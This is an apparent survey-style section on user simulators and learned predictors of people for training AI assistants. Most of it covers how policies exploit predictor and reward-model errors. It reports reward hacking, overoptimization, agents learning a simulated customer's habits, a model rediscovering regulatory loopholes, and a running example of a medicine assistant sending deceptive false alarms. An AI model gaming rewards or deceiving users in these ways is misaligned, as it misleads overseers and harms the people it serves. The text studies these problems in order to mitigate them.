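Suh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these differences matter to real users. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one small assistant with the same judges and scoring rules, changing only the simulated user. In the simplest version, an assistant model played the user. Other versions started from a real person's opening message or gave the role-playing model a trait such as impatience. The last simulator was the same model, trained further on real users' messages.

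The researchers had AI judges compare the results on 1,024 held-out conversations, then ran a study with 283 people. Each person worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns, each time choosing between side-by-side replies from two unnamed assistants.

| Simulated user during training | Wins against the untrained assistant, AI judges | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
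|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing model with a personality | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 58.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no preference, so training with a role-playing user brought people no measurable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both the untrained assistant (58.1%) and the one trained with the role-player (57.3%). The effect is modest but clear, since the 95% interval for the 58.1% win rate starts at 54.3%, which is above 50%. According to the AI judges, the advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how the user behaves.

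Replacing the role-player with a newer model, and then with one more than twice as large, brought no significant gain. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0%. A more capable role-player writes better English, whereas training directs the fine-tuned simulator's extra ability towards matching people. Suh and colleagues also found that assistants trained with role-players did much worse when paired with a different simulator, which suggests they had overfitted to one simulator's quirks.

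### Starting weights or training signal

In the main comparison, all the simulators, including the successful one, started from the same post-trained model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The fine-tuned simulators of other sizes also started from post-trained models. To get a useful predictor of people, Suh and colleagues needed to train the network on what people had actually written, but they did not need to start from a base model.

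This is compatible with Li and colleagues' failed attempt to restore prediction. Suh and colleagues found that such training made an assistant a better simulator, while Li and colleagues found that a retrained assistant could not catch up with a base model that had the same extra training. The UserLM experiments suggest that both the training signal and the starting model matter. A UserLM that started from a base model predicted users' messages better than one that started from an assistant, and starting from the larger of two assistants gave a worse result than starting from the smaller one.

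Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, makes the fullest case for base models. Kang, who also worked on the experiment with 283 people, treats the probability of a person's next message $u$, given the conversation $c$, as a weighted average. In simplified notation, it is

$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid c)\, P(u \mid z, c)$$

where $z$ stands for everything hidden about the writer, such as their identity, beliefs and intentions. To predict the message well, a model has to weigh up the many people who might be writing. Pretraining on text by a great many authors encourages this. Post-training teaches the network to write as one kind of author, a helpful and careful assistant, and much of what it writes as a user still sounds like that author.

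Kang compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models on five collections of conversations. On Reddit comments, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of about 13 on human text and 21 on its own text. After post-training for reasoning, its perplexity was 86 on human text and 3 on its own. But the damage varied greatly between models. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, perplexity on human text rose only from about 11 to 13. Heavy reinforcement learning may cause most of the harm, although one pair of models can't establish that.

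A travel-planning task shows the difference. The user, real or simulated, had a private list of wishes, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both said they were fine. The instruction-tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating. Real people mentioned 0.9 wishes per message on average, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and instruction-tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. A medicine assistant that practised on instruction-tuned models would meet patients who explain at once why they skip their pills, so it would get no practice at finding out the reason.

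Some results are unfavourable to base models. Naous and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama 3 models on users' messages in WildChat. Before any further training, the 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 48, worse than the 21 of the assistant made from it. Kang's result may differ because Kang formatted the conversations for base models as natural text, since the base models in the game experiments also depended heavily on how the prompt ended. Training on users' messages lowered the perplexity to about 4, a gain far larger than the initial gap between base model and assistant in either direction.

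Base models are also difficult to direct, because they do not follow instructions. One of Kang's two methods for dealing with this is to put a life story before the question. The base model writes thousands of answers to "Tell me about yourself", the researcher picks stories whose narrators match the population of interest, and the model then continues each story by answering a survey. On Pew Research Center opinion surveys, the model's answers matched the spread of real answers more closely with these stories than with lists of demographic traits. A developer could give a predictor a similar account of a patient's life and get a forecast for that kind of person.

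The other method, which Kang calls *tandem modelling*, divides the work between two networks. A base model writes several candidate messages, and an instruction-tuned model chooses the one that best fits the conversation but may not change a word:

$$\hat u = \arg\max_{u \in \{u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(N)}\}} s(u, c), \qquad u^{(i)} \sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c)$$

Here $s$ is the instruction-tuned model's score. The tandem's messages were almost as varied as the base model's. Kang also labelled each message by its function, such as requesting or informing, and compared the distribution of three-turn sequences with that in real conversations. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical. The tandem scored 0.28, the larger base models about 0.33, and the larger post-trained models between 0.32 and 0.39. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) develops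 the same approach.

Varied wording does not guarantee accurate choices, however. Suppose that 40% of people would accept an offer and the base model reproduces this rate. If it writes four independent candidates and the other model picks an acceptance whenever there is one, the tandem accepts 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time. The selection would reintroduce the normative bias. To get accurate probabilities from a tandem, a developer would have to ensure that the selecting model rejected only incoherent messages, or count the choices in the base model's candidates before the selection.

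Kang found one exception to the pattern in the sequences of turns. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched real conversations slightly better than its base version. Suh and colleagues started from this instruction-tuned version in their main comparison, so their success may be weaker evidence about models with heavier post-training.

The successful fine-tuned simulator doesn't show that one network can do both jobs at once, because fine-tuning gave Suh and colleagues a second set of weights, which they used only to predict. None of these experiments trained a single network with a loss covering both the user's and the assistant's turns in the same conversations. That would be the fairest test of whether acting and predicting conflict, or whether assistants predict people badly mainly because nobody trains them to do it. Until someone runs that test, a developer who needs forecasts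 is safer using a separate copy trained on real reactions. Given enough records of reactions, training the copy is much cheaper than building a predictor from scratch.

### Simulators that also judge the assistant

Recent work has begun to combine jobs differently, by moving the reward into the predictor. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators trained to produce a private reaction before each message. The reaction includes a thought, a rating of the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5, and whether the user is about to complain. The message alone may not reveal dissatisfaction, because a real user who gets a poor answer often just rephrases the question.

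The simulators started from base versions of Google's Gemma 3. Learning to write the private reactions also made them better at predicting the messages. For the 12-billion-parameter model, perplexity on real users' messages fell from 3.33 to 3.13. It makes sense that predicting someone's opinion and predicting their next message help each other, since both are descriptive tasks, whereas predicting and acting often don't. On the conversations Dou and colleagues collected, the trained simulators' ratings correlated at about 0.4 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for assistants playing users without a profile. The improvement was significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest.

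The researchers then used the simulated ratings as the reward for training an assistant, so they didn't need a separate judge. The assistant met 41.4% of the requirements on a set of real tasks, up from 28.8% before training. An assistant trained with the same simulator and an external judge met 41.1%, but training it took more than twice as much computing power.

This experiment also gives reason to be cautious about how much realism matters. An assistant trained with a role-playing simulator and an external judge reached 39.8%, almost as good as the rest. On the same set of tasks, Suh and colleagues had found a gap of eight percentage points between their plainest role-player and their fine-tuned simulator. The two experiments used different assistants and gave rewards at different points. The later one also began every conversation with a real user's message, which had narrowed the gap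 in Suh and colleagues' work. Human judges might also have noticed differences that the automatic scoring missed.

An overseer loses some of the benefits of separation when the simulator is also the judge. A simulated patient who believes a false alarm would rate it highly, and an accurate simulator should predict that rating because real patients would give it. An external judge can apply a rule against deception that the patient cannot apply. Developers could keep that option by using the simulated rating as one part of the reward and subtracting a separate penalty for deception.

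The ratings also depend on where the private reactions come from. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the users, wrote them after reading the conversations, so the predictor was trained partly on an assistant's idea of what users think. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead draws on a collection in which users explained why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. Their explanations are closer to real evidence, though people don't always know or admit their reasons.

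Some developers now train the simulators themselves by reinforcement learning. This can undo the advantage of starting with a predictor, because a simulator rewarded for seeming human is no longer judged on accuracy alone. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained simulators from a base model and then improved them with rewards from an AI judge. The simulators learned tricks that raised their scores from the judge, and the researchers had to add detectors for those tricks. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports the same problem with a judge trained once to tell real conversations from simulated ones. Simulators trained against this fixed judge could become easier to distinguish from real users, because they learned to exploit its errors about what sounds natural. Retraining the judge alongside the simulator prevented this. UserLM-2.0,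 a simulator trained this way, scored 46.2%, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, but the remaining gap to real conversations was about as large as that gain.

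## How a policy exploits the predictor's mistakes

A policy trained against a fixed predictor learns to exploit the predictor's errors, just as a simulator trained against a fixed judge learns to exploit the judge's. Suppose the medicine assistant can choose among 1,000 honest wordings of its reminder. The predictor is right about 999 of them, and the best of those, the gentle reminder, has a 0.70 chance of working. The predictor gives the last one, an odd phrase that no patient has ever received, a 0.95 chance of working, but the true chance is 0.50. The predictor's average error across all the wordings is only 0.00045, yet the policy picks the odd phrase every time, and patients take fewer pills than if it had sent nothing (0.55).

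Model exploitation occurs when a policy chooses a wording because the predictor overrates it, and it can happen without the policy detecting the error. A wording can get the highest forecast because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, and a longer list contains more overrated wordings. Suppose every wording has a true success rate of 0.70 and the forecasts miss at random, typically by 0.05. The highest of 10 forecasts will average about 0.78, and the highest of 1,000 about 0.86.

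Random errors of this kind are disappointing but fairly harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for them, which in the terms of this example is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true chance} \mid \text{forecast } f] = m + (f-m)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true chance})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true chance})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

where $m$ is the average chance. If the true chances vary as much as the errors do, half of any forecast advantage is real. With an average of 0.70, a wording forecast at 0.90 would really work about 80% of the time, so searching for high forecasts still helps. The odd phrase is worse because it is unlike anything in the training data, where the predictor's errors can be far larger than usual. There, searching harder can lower the true result.

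### When a predictor reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average total reward, with later rewards discounted, that policy $\pi$ would earn if the world followed the transition model $T$. The true model $T$ and a learned model $\hat T$ are *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

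Always sending the gentle reminder actually scores 0.70 and always sending the odd phrase scores 0.50, but the predictor forecasts 0.70 and 0.95, which reverses their ranking. The definition concerns only how the policies rank, so a predictor that overstated the effect of every message by 0.10 would be wrong about all of them but would not mislead a policy that had to pick one.

A policy can exploit even a predictor that ranks the individual messages correctly, because the policy can also mix them. In this invented example, the predictor makes one small mistake, about the gentle reminder.

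| Policy | True chance the pill is taken | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a reminder | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always send the gentle reminder | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Always send the false alarm | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Send the false alarm on 55% of days, nothing on the rest | 0.715 | 0.715 |

The predictor ranks the three messages correctly, but it ranks the mixture in the last row below the gentle reminder, even though the mixture actually gets more pills taken.

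The paper's main theorem is that a reversal like this almost always exists. A policy's value changes smoothly with its probabilities, so at any policy one can compare how small adjustments affect the true value and the predicted value. If an adjustment raises one and lowers the other, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such adjustment exists at any policy, the two models must rank all policies identically. So any learned model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable, leaving aside models that give every policy the same score.

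The theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy and all small enough adjustments to it. The set of all nearly optimal policies qualifies, so the theorem still applies if a developer considers only good policies. It doesn't cover a short list of approved policies, but the paper gives an example of a finite list for which no imperfect model is both informative and safe. With a short list, though, a developer could test every policy on real patients instead of trusting the forecasts.

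Joar Skalse and colleagues had defined *reward hacking* in the same way in 2022, with two reward functions in place of the two models. Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. For a reversed pair, we can construct an artificial reward that scores each action in each situation by how much more often $\pi'$ takes it there than $\pi$ does in the real world. With perfectly accurate forecasts, this reward ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, just as the faulty model did. Someone who saw only that the assistant preferred the odd phrase therefore couldn't tell whether its forecast or its reward was wrong, which is a good reason to log the two separately.

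If the assistant earned its point for sending a message, regardless of what happened to the pill, no mistake in the predictor could mislead it, but the reward could still be the wrong one.

### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

Many reversals are too small to matter, like the one in the table. The paper therefore defines a weaker property. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each prefers its favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than

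$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the probability the predictor assigns to any event, after any action in any situation. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps that contribute substantially to the total. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10.

Suppose the medicine predictor is never wrong by more than one percentage point, so $\delta = 0.01$, and the developer can accept reversals of up to one pill, so $\varepsilon = 1$. Then $H = (2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ days, and an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 is within the limit because its horizon is 10 days. With a factor of 0.99 the horizon is 100 days, ten times as long, and the largest error would have to be about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times smaller.

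The condition is hard to meet. The error of 0.45 on the odd phrase alone cuts the safe horizon to about 2.5 days, however accurate the other 999 forecasts are. Simulating shorter sequences doesn't help if a critic estimates all the later reward, as in Dreamer, because the discount factor still sets the horizon.

The paper proves that the bound is tight: any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one pair of models with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A particular predictor may still be much safer than the bound suggests. The proofs also assume finitely many situations and actions. A bigger obstacle for a human model is that nobody can measure $\delta$, which would require knowing the worst error over every message and state of mind. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly errors add up than for certifying that a system is safe.

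### Overoptimizing a reward model

A reward model predicts people's judgments, so a policy can exploit its errors too. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this in 2022. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized replies against one of the smaller models and scored them with the large one, which they called the gold model.

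They tried two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates $n$ replies and keeps the one the small model likes most. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 replies to choose from. Choosing among more replies would make the result worse, although the small model's score would keep rising. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

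They suggest that random error accounts for part of the shortfall in $\alpha$, and that unfamiliar replies mostly cause $\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, though they compared only two sizes. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did no better than stopping training early, a result they thought might depend on their settings.

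The experiment leaves out a further gap, between what raters approve and what people want, because the gold model was correct by definition.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods such as direct preference optimization, which merge the reward model into the policy, so merging the two doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

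In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria that a reply should meet. On difficult medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

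$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence from the starting policy. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no reliable gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so a thousand times the data raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve fitted well, but plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact square root.

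### Learning the habits of a simulated user

An assistant can exploit a user simulator even when the simulator doesn't score it. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents handle customer requests by changing records in a database, and the reward depends on how closely the records match the correct result. The reward is objective, but the simulated customer still controls what the agent finds out. An agent that learns which phrases make this customer give extra hints can get a higher reward without becoming better at the job.

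To test for this, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer each time. The two runs differed only in the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At 0.1 the customer almost always used its most likely phrasing, and at 1.0 it varied much more. The researchers then tested both trained models with the same simulator and with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

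| | Customer at temperature 0.1 | Customer at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as customer | High throughout | Not singled out in the analysis |
| Test with GPT-4.1 as customer | In retail tasks, peaked around step 600–700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually better |

The agent trained with the predictable customer had learned that customer's habits, and the problem did not show up in its training reward or in a test with the same simulator. The same concern applies to the main result in *LOGIGEN*, in which a 32-billion-parameter agent solved 79.5% of the tasks on a customer-service benchmark, up from 40.7% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and the test. The gain is probably mostly real, because the agent had trained with the more varied customer, but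 a different simulator would have been a harder test.

GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so an agent could exploit habits that all language models share. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the other speaker's errors. If a simulated patient accepts whatever the medicine assistant says, the assistant would learn in training that explanations are unnecessary.

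A policy can also score well in a simulator by exploiting faults in the reward rather than the simulator's mistakes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score well under simulated regulations, while a fixed language model worked out the consequences of each plan. In 32 settings based on real rules that lawmakers or regulators later tightened, the model rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes. These loopholes were real faults in the rules, which served as the reward. The false alarm in the medicine example exploits the same kind of fault, because it really does work 85% of the time, whereas the odd phrase works only in the forecast.

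The researchers also checked whether the model could tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It couldn't reliably, and they take this as evidence that it was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator. The match with historical loopholes is better evidence, because training can teach a policy to use a simulator's quirk even if the policy can't identify it when asked.

### Better simulators, and simulators trained against the policy

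The *LOGIGEN* experiment suggests one easy remedy, which is to make the simulated user less predictable. Zeng and colleagues also propose using several different models as users, with varied personalities and occasional interruptions. This variety helps when the simulators make different mistakes, but if they all overrate the odd phrase, the policy will still choose it.

More realistic behaviour from the simulator helps too. *MIMESIS* reports that agents trained with its purpose-built simulator, a 9-billion-parameter model that stayed frozen during their training, beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with all nine user models held out of training. So a frozen predictor can train policies that work with other users, but those nine users were also language models. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on real people, and used different AI judges for training and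 testing.

A more ambitious remedy is to search for exploitable errors deliberately and correct them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe this as a game between a simulator $\hat M$ and an adversarial policy $\pi$:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

$V_\pi(M)$ is the reward the policy earns in the real environment, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is the reward the simulator predicts it would earn. The adversary searches for the policy with the largest gap between the two, and training adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. Ordinary training reduces the simulator's average error over its data, and one bad forecast in a thousand would barely change that average.

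Searching through every policy would be impractical. The researchers prove that the largest gap is at most a constant times the total error that the best error-seeking policy could accumulate. The error at each step is the distance between the real next situation and the predicted one. Finding such a policy is a standard reinforcement-learning problem, with the simulator's error as the reward. In each round, a separate network estimates where the simulator is wrong, a data-gathering policy visits those situations in the real environment, and the simulator trains on the resulting data.

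In five simulated control tasks, this reduced errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favors the method because the ordinary simulator had only the original, biased data, while the new one could collect more data where it was weak.

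A second experiment compared the methods more fairly by giving both a million steps in the real environment. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real performance in all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary method's simulators failed in three.

Like MuZero's training, the game's stated goal only requires the policies' values to be right, so a medicine simulator could still confuse nausea with forgetting. The practical algorithm compares whole situations, which should preserve more of the information an overseer would want to read.

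A greater difficulty with people is that the method needs real data to correct the simulator in exactly the situations where it is worst. Collecting that data for a pendulum only takes time. For the medicine assistant, it would mean sending real patients the odd phrase, and perhaps false alarms.

### Penalising uncertainty

A developer who can't collect such data might tell the policy to avoid actions whose results the predictor is unsure about. The usual method trains several copies of the predictor and subtracts a penalty when they disagree:

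$$\text{score}(a) = \text{average forecast}(a) - \lambda \times \text{disagreement}(a)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the copies' forecasts for the odd phrase average 0.95, and their forecasts for the gentle reminder agree. If their disagreement about the odd phrase is 0.30, its score drops to 0.65 and the gentle reminder wins. If all the copies learned the same mistake from the same records, the disagreement might be only 0.05. The odd phrase would then score 0.90 and still win.

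*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found a different problem. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using 32 laser beams to measure distance. At each step it considered 50 sequences of ten actions and scored each sequence by how close it ended to the goal, with a penalty for risk. Wang kept the world model and the planner the same and changed only the measure of risk.

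| Weight on the penalty | Model disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 26% to 34%, or from about 52 to 68 collisions in 200 runs. The other three signals cut it to between 1% and 14%.

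This happened because the models disagreed where movement was hard to forecast, whereas collisions happen close to obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only 0.11. Avoiding uncertainty pushed the robot towards predictable places, and in narrow corridors these were often close to an obstacle. A medicine assistant with the same penalty might choose a message with a well-documented bad effect over a harmless one it has rarely tried.

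Wang describes the successful signals as feedback from the world. The collision predictor was trained on records of how past runs ended, and the other two signals use distances that the robot's sensors can measure. But the planner has to use predicted distances when it compares future paths, so these signals still depend on the predictor. They focus the planner on the forecasts relevant to a crash.

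The experiment measured collisions, not whether the robot chose plans that the model overrated, so it shows that disagreement can be a bad measure of danger but not that penalising disagreement fails to prevent exploitation. Wang also limits the finding to settings where the robot can't observe everything and where outcomes can suddenly get much worse, as in a crash. Uncertainty penalties work better in smoother, fully observed tasks. People are only partly observable, so a developer shouldn't assume that the medicine assistant belongs with those easier tasks. Wang advises checking a risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it. A developer who did this for the robot would have rejected disagreement, which distinguished dangerous moments from safe ones only slightly better than chance.

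### What freezing the predictor protects

Freezing the predictor while the policy trains, as in Dreamer, keeps the forecasts descriptive. But it also leaves the predictor's existing errors in place, and the policy can exploit them for as long as it searches.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a second predictor out of training and using it only for tests. *LOGIGEN* used GPT-4.1 this way and found a decline that the training simulator had missed. This is an advantage of separate models, provided that the two predictors don't make the same mistakes. The developer also has to avoid training against the second predictor after it reveals a problem.

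The other option is to alternate. The developer freezes the predictor, trains the policy for a while, collects real outcomes, retrains the predictor on them and starts again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reward models. If $k$ rounds cover the same total distance $d$ as one long round, the final gold score is higher by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

They did not test this estimate, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. It also does not reduce ordinary random error, which affects $\alpha$.

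In the medicine assistant example, the policy might send the odd phrase to 100 patients in the first round, and about 50 would take their pills. Retraining on those results would lower the forecast from 0.95 to near 0.50, and the policy would switch to the gentle reminder or to the next overrated phrase. The predictor would remain descriptive because it would still learn only from what happened. But about 20 of those patients would have missed a pill they would have taken with the gentle reminder.

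## Whether a capable policy learns its own model of people

A developer can put the predictor in separate weights and freeze it, so that the policy cannot distort the forecasts. Controlling what the policy learns is harder. A medicine assistant that practises long enough against a simulated patient may learn much of what the simulator contains about patients. The developer would then have a second model of people, which nobody had tested for accuracy or could read. A theorem from 2025 gives conditions under which a policy must contain such knowledge, and experiments on language models have found some of it.

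### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, someone who sees only which action it picks for each goal can recover an approximate world model, meaning a model of how the environment responds to actions. This holds for any training method, including those that never build an explicit predictor.

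Two numbers describe the agent. The *goal depth* $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals, achieved in order, that the agent can handle. The *failure rate* $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.2 reaches it at least 40% of the time. The theorem then limits the error in the extracted probability $\hat P$ that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$:

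$$\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ on the right is the true probability. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.06 for one that can handle 201.

### How an agent's choices reveal its forecasts

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an overseer wants to know the chance that a person takes the pill after a gentle reminder. The overseer tells the assistant to first turn on a green or a red light. Green means that at most $k$ of the next ten gentle reminders must lead to the person taking the pill, and red means that more than $k$ must. A competent assistant picks the colour whose condition is more likely to be met. If the true chance is 0.70, its options are as follows.

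| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ pills (green) | Chance of more than $k$ pills (red) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The overseer can infer from the switch from red to green between 6 and 7 that the chance is between about 0.65 and 0.74. If the true chance were 0.45, the switch would come between 3 and 4. An assistant with a $\delta$ of 0.2 can choose the worse colour only when that colour's chance is at least 80% of the better one's, and none of these rows meets that condition. The overseer can also stop as soon as the light comes on, so no patient has to receive a reminder.

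Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for sending the reminder in the right situation and one for the result. The light adds one sub-goal to the total, so a depth of 51 allows 25 trials. When $\delta$ is zero, the bound equals the standard error from watching 25 real trials, which is 0.10 when the true chance is one half. The agent's choices are therefore about as informative as a small experiment on the environment.

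The bound is much weaker for rare events. If one reminder in a hundred causes a panic attack, an agent with a depth of 201 and a $\delta$ of 0.2 could be wrong about that chance by 0.011, which is more than the chance itself, so it need not know whether panic attacks ever happen. For common events, even a poor agent has to know a lot if its goals are long enough. With a $\delta$ of 0.9, the error bound is the same 0.06 at a depth of 1,601.

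Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and a policy, and their method derives a world model from a goal and a policy. Their method avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in human behaviour because the overseer sets the goal and the theorem assumes that the agent is good at reaching it. Without some assumption about competence, a wrong choice of colour could reflect either a bad forecast or bad planning.

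They also tested the method on agents that broke this assumption, in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. So the method can work for agents with uneven abilities, at least in a very small world.

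### Agents that care only about the next step

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that chooses optimally whatever the transition probability is, so the probability can't be inferred from its choices. An assistant that aims only to get today's pill taken has to know that a gentle reminder works better than silence, but not that the chances of success are 0.70 and 0.55.

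This matters for chat assistants because the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback scores one reply and then stops. The theorem gives no reason to think such training would teach a policy how people react over time. The assistant's knowledge of those reactions would come mainly from the base model. Training in long conversations with simulated users, or on tasks that take many steps, is closer to the theorem's setting, and developers now do much more of it. A developer who wanted to keep a policy ignorant of people would have to give up some of this training, and probably some of the usefulness it brings.

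### Random choices and hidden facts

The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its environment and never chooses at random. Neither is true of a chat assistant, which cannot see a user's mood and samples its words. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. The either-or goals show why. An assistant that picked the light's colour by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so it would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent while knowing nothing about the person. Below that threshold, the error for goals with $N$ trials (a depth of $2N+1$) is at most

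$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac{1}{N}, \qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With the same $P$ and $\delta$ as before, this comes to 0.21 at depth 51 and 0.09 at depth 201, compared with 0.11 and 0.06 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Randomising makes the policy's knowledge harder to extract, but a good enough agent must still have it.

Cifuentes's proof also requires less generality from the agent. Formally, the goal "at most seven pills in ten days" is a list of every order in which the pills could be taken or missed, and an either-or goal over ten reminders covers all 1,024 orders. The new proof uses goals that offer only two sequences each. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the original $1/\sqrt n$.

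### How far the theorem reaches when people are involved

If people are part of the environment, its transitions include their reactions, so a world model of that environment includes a model of people. But people fit the theorem's assumptions badly. The environment must have finitely many situations and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any situation to any other. The proof relies on this last condition because the agent has to return to the same situation for each trial. A patient who has caught the assistant lying may never trust it again, which would make the earlier situation unreachable, and even repeating an honest reminder changes the situation a little.

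A developer could include the patient's memories and trust in the assistant in the description of the situation, but a lasting loss of trust would still be a one-way change. The theorem is therefore better read as a strong reason to expect, rather than a proof, that a policy that handles people well over many steps contains a model of them.

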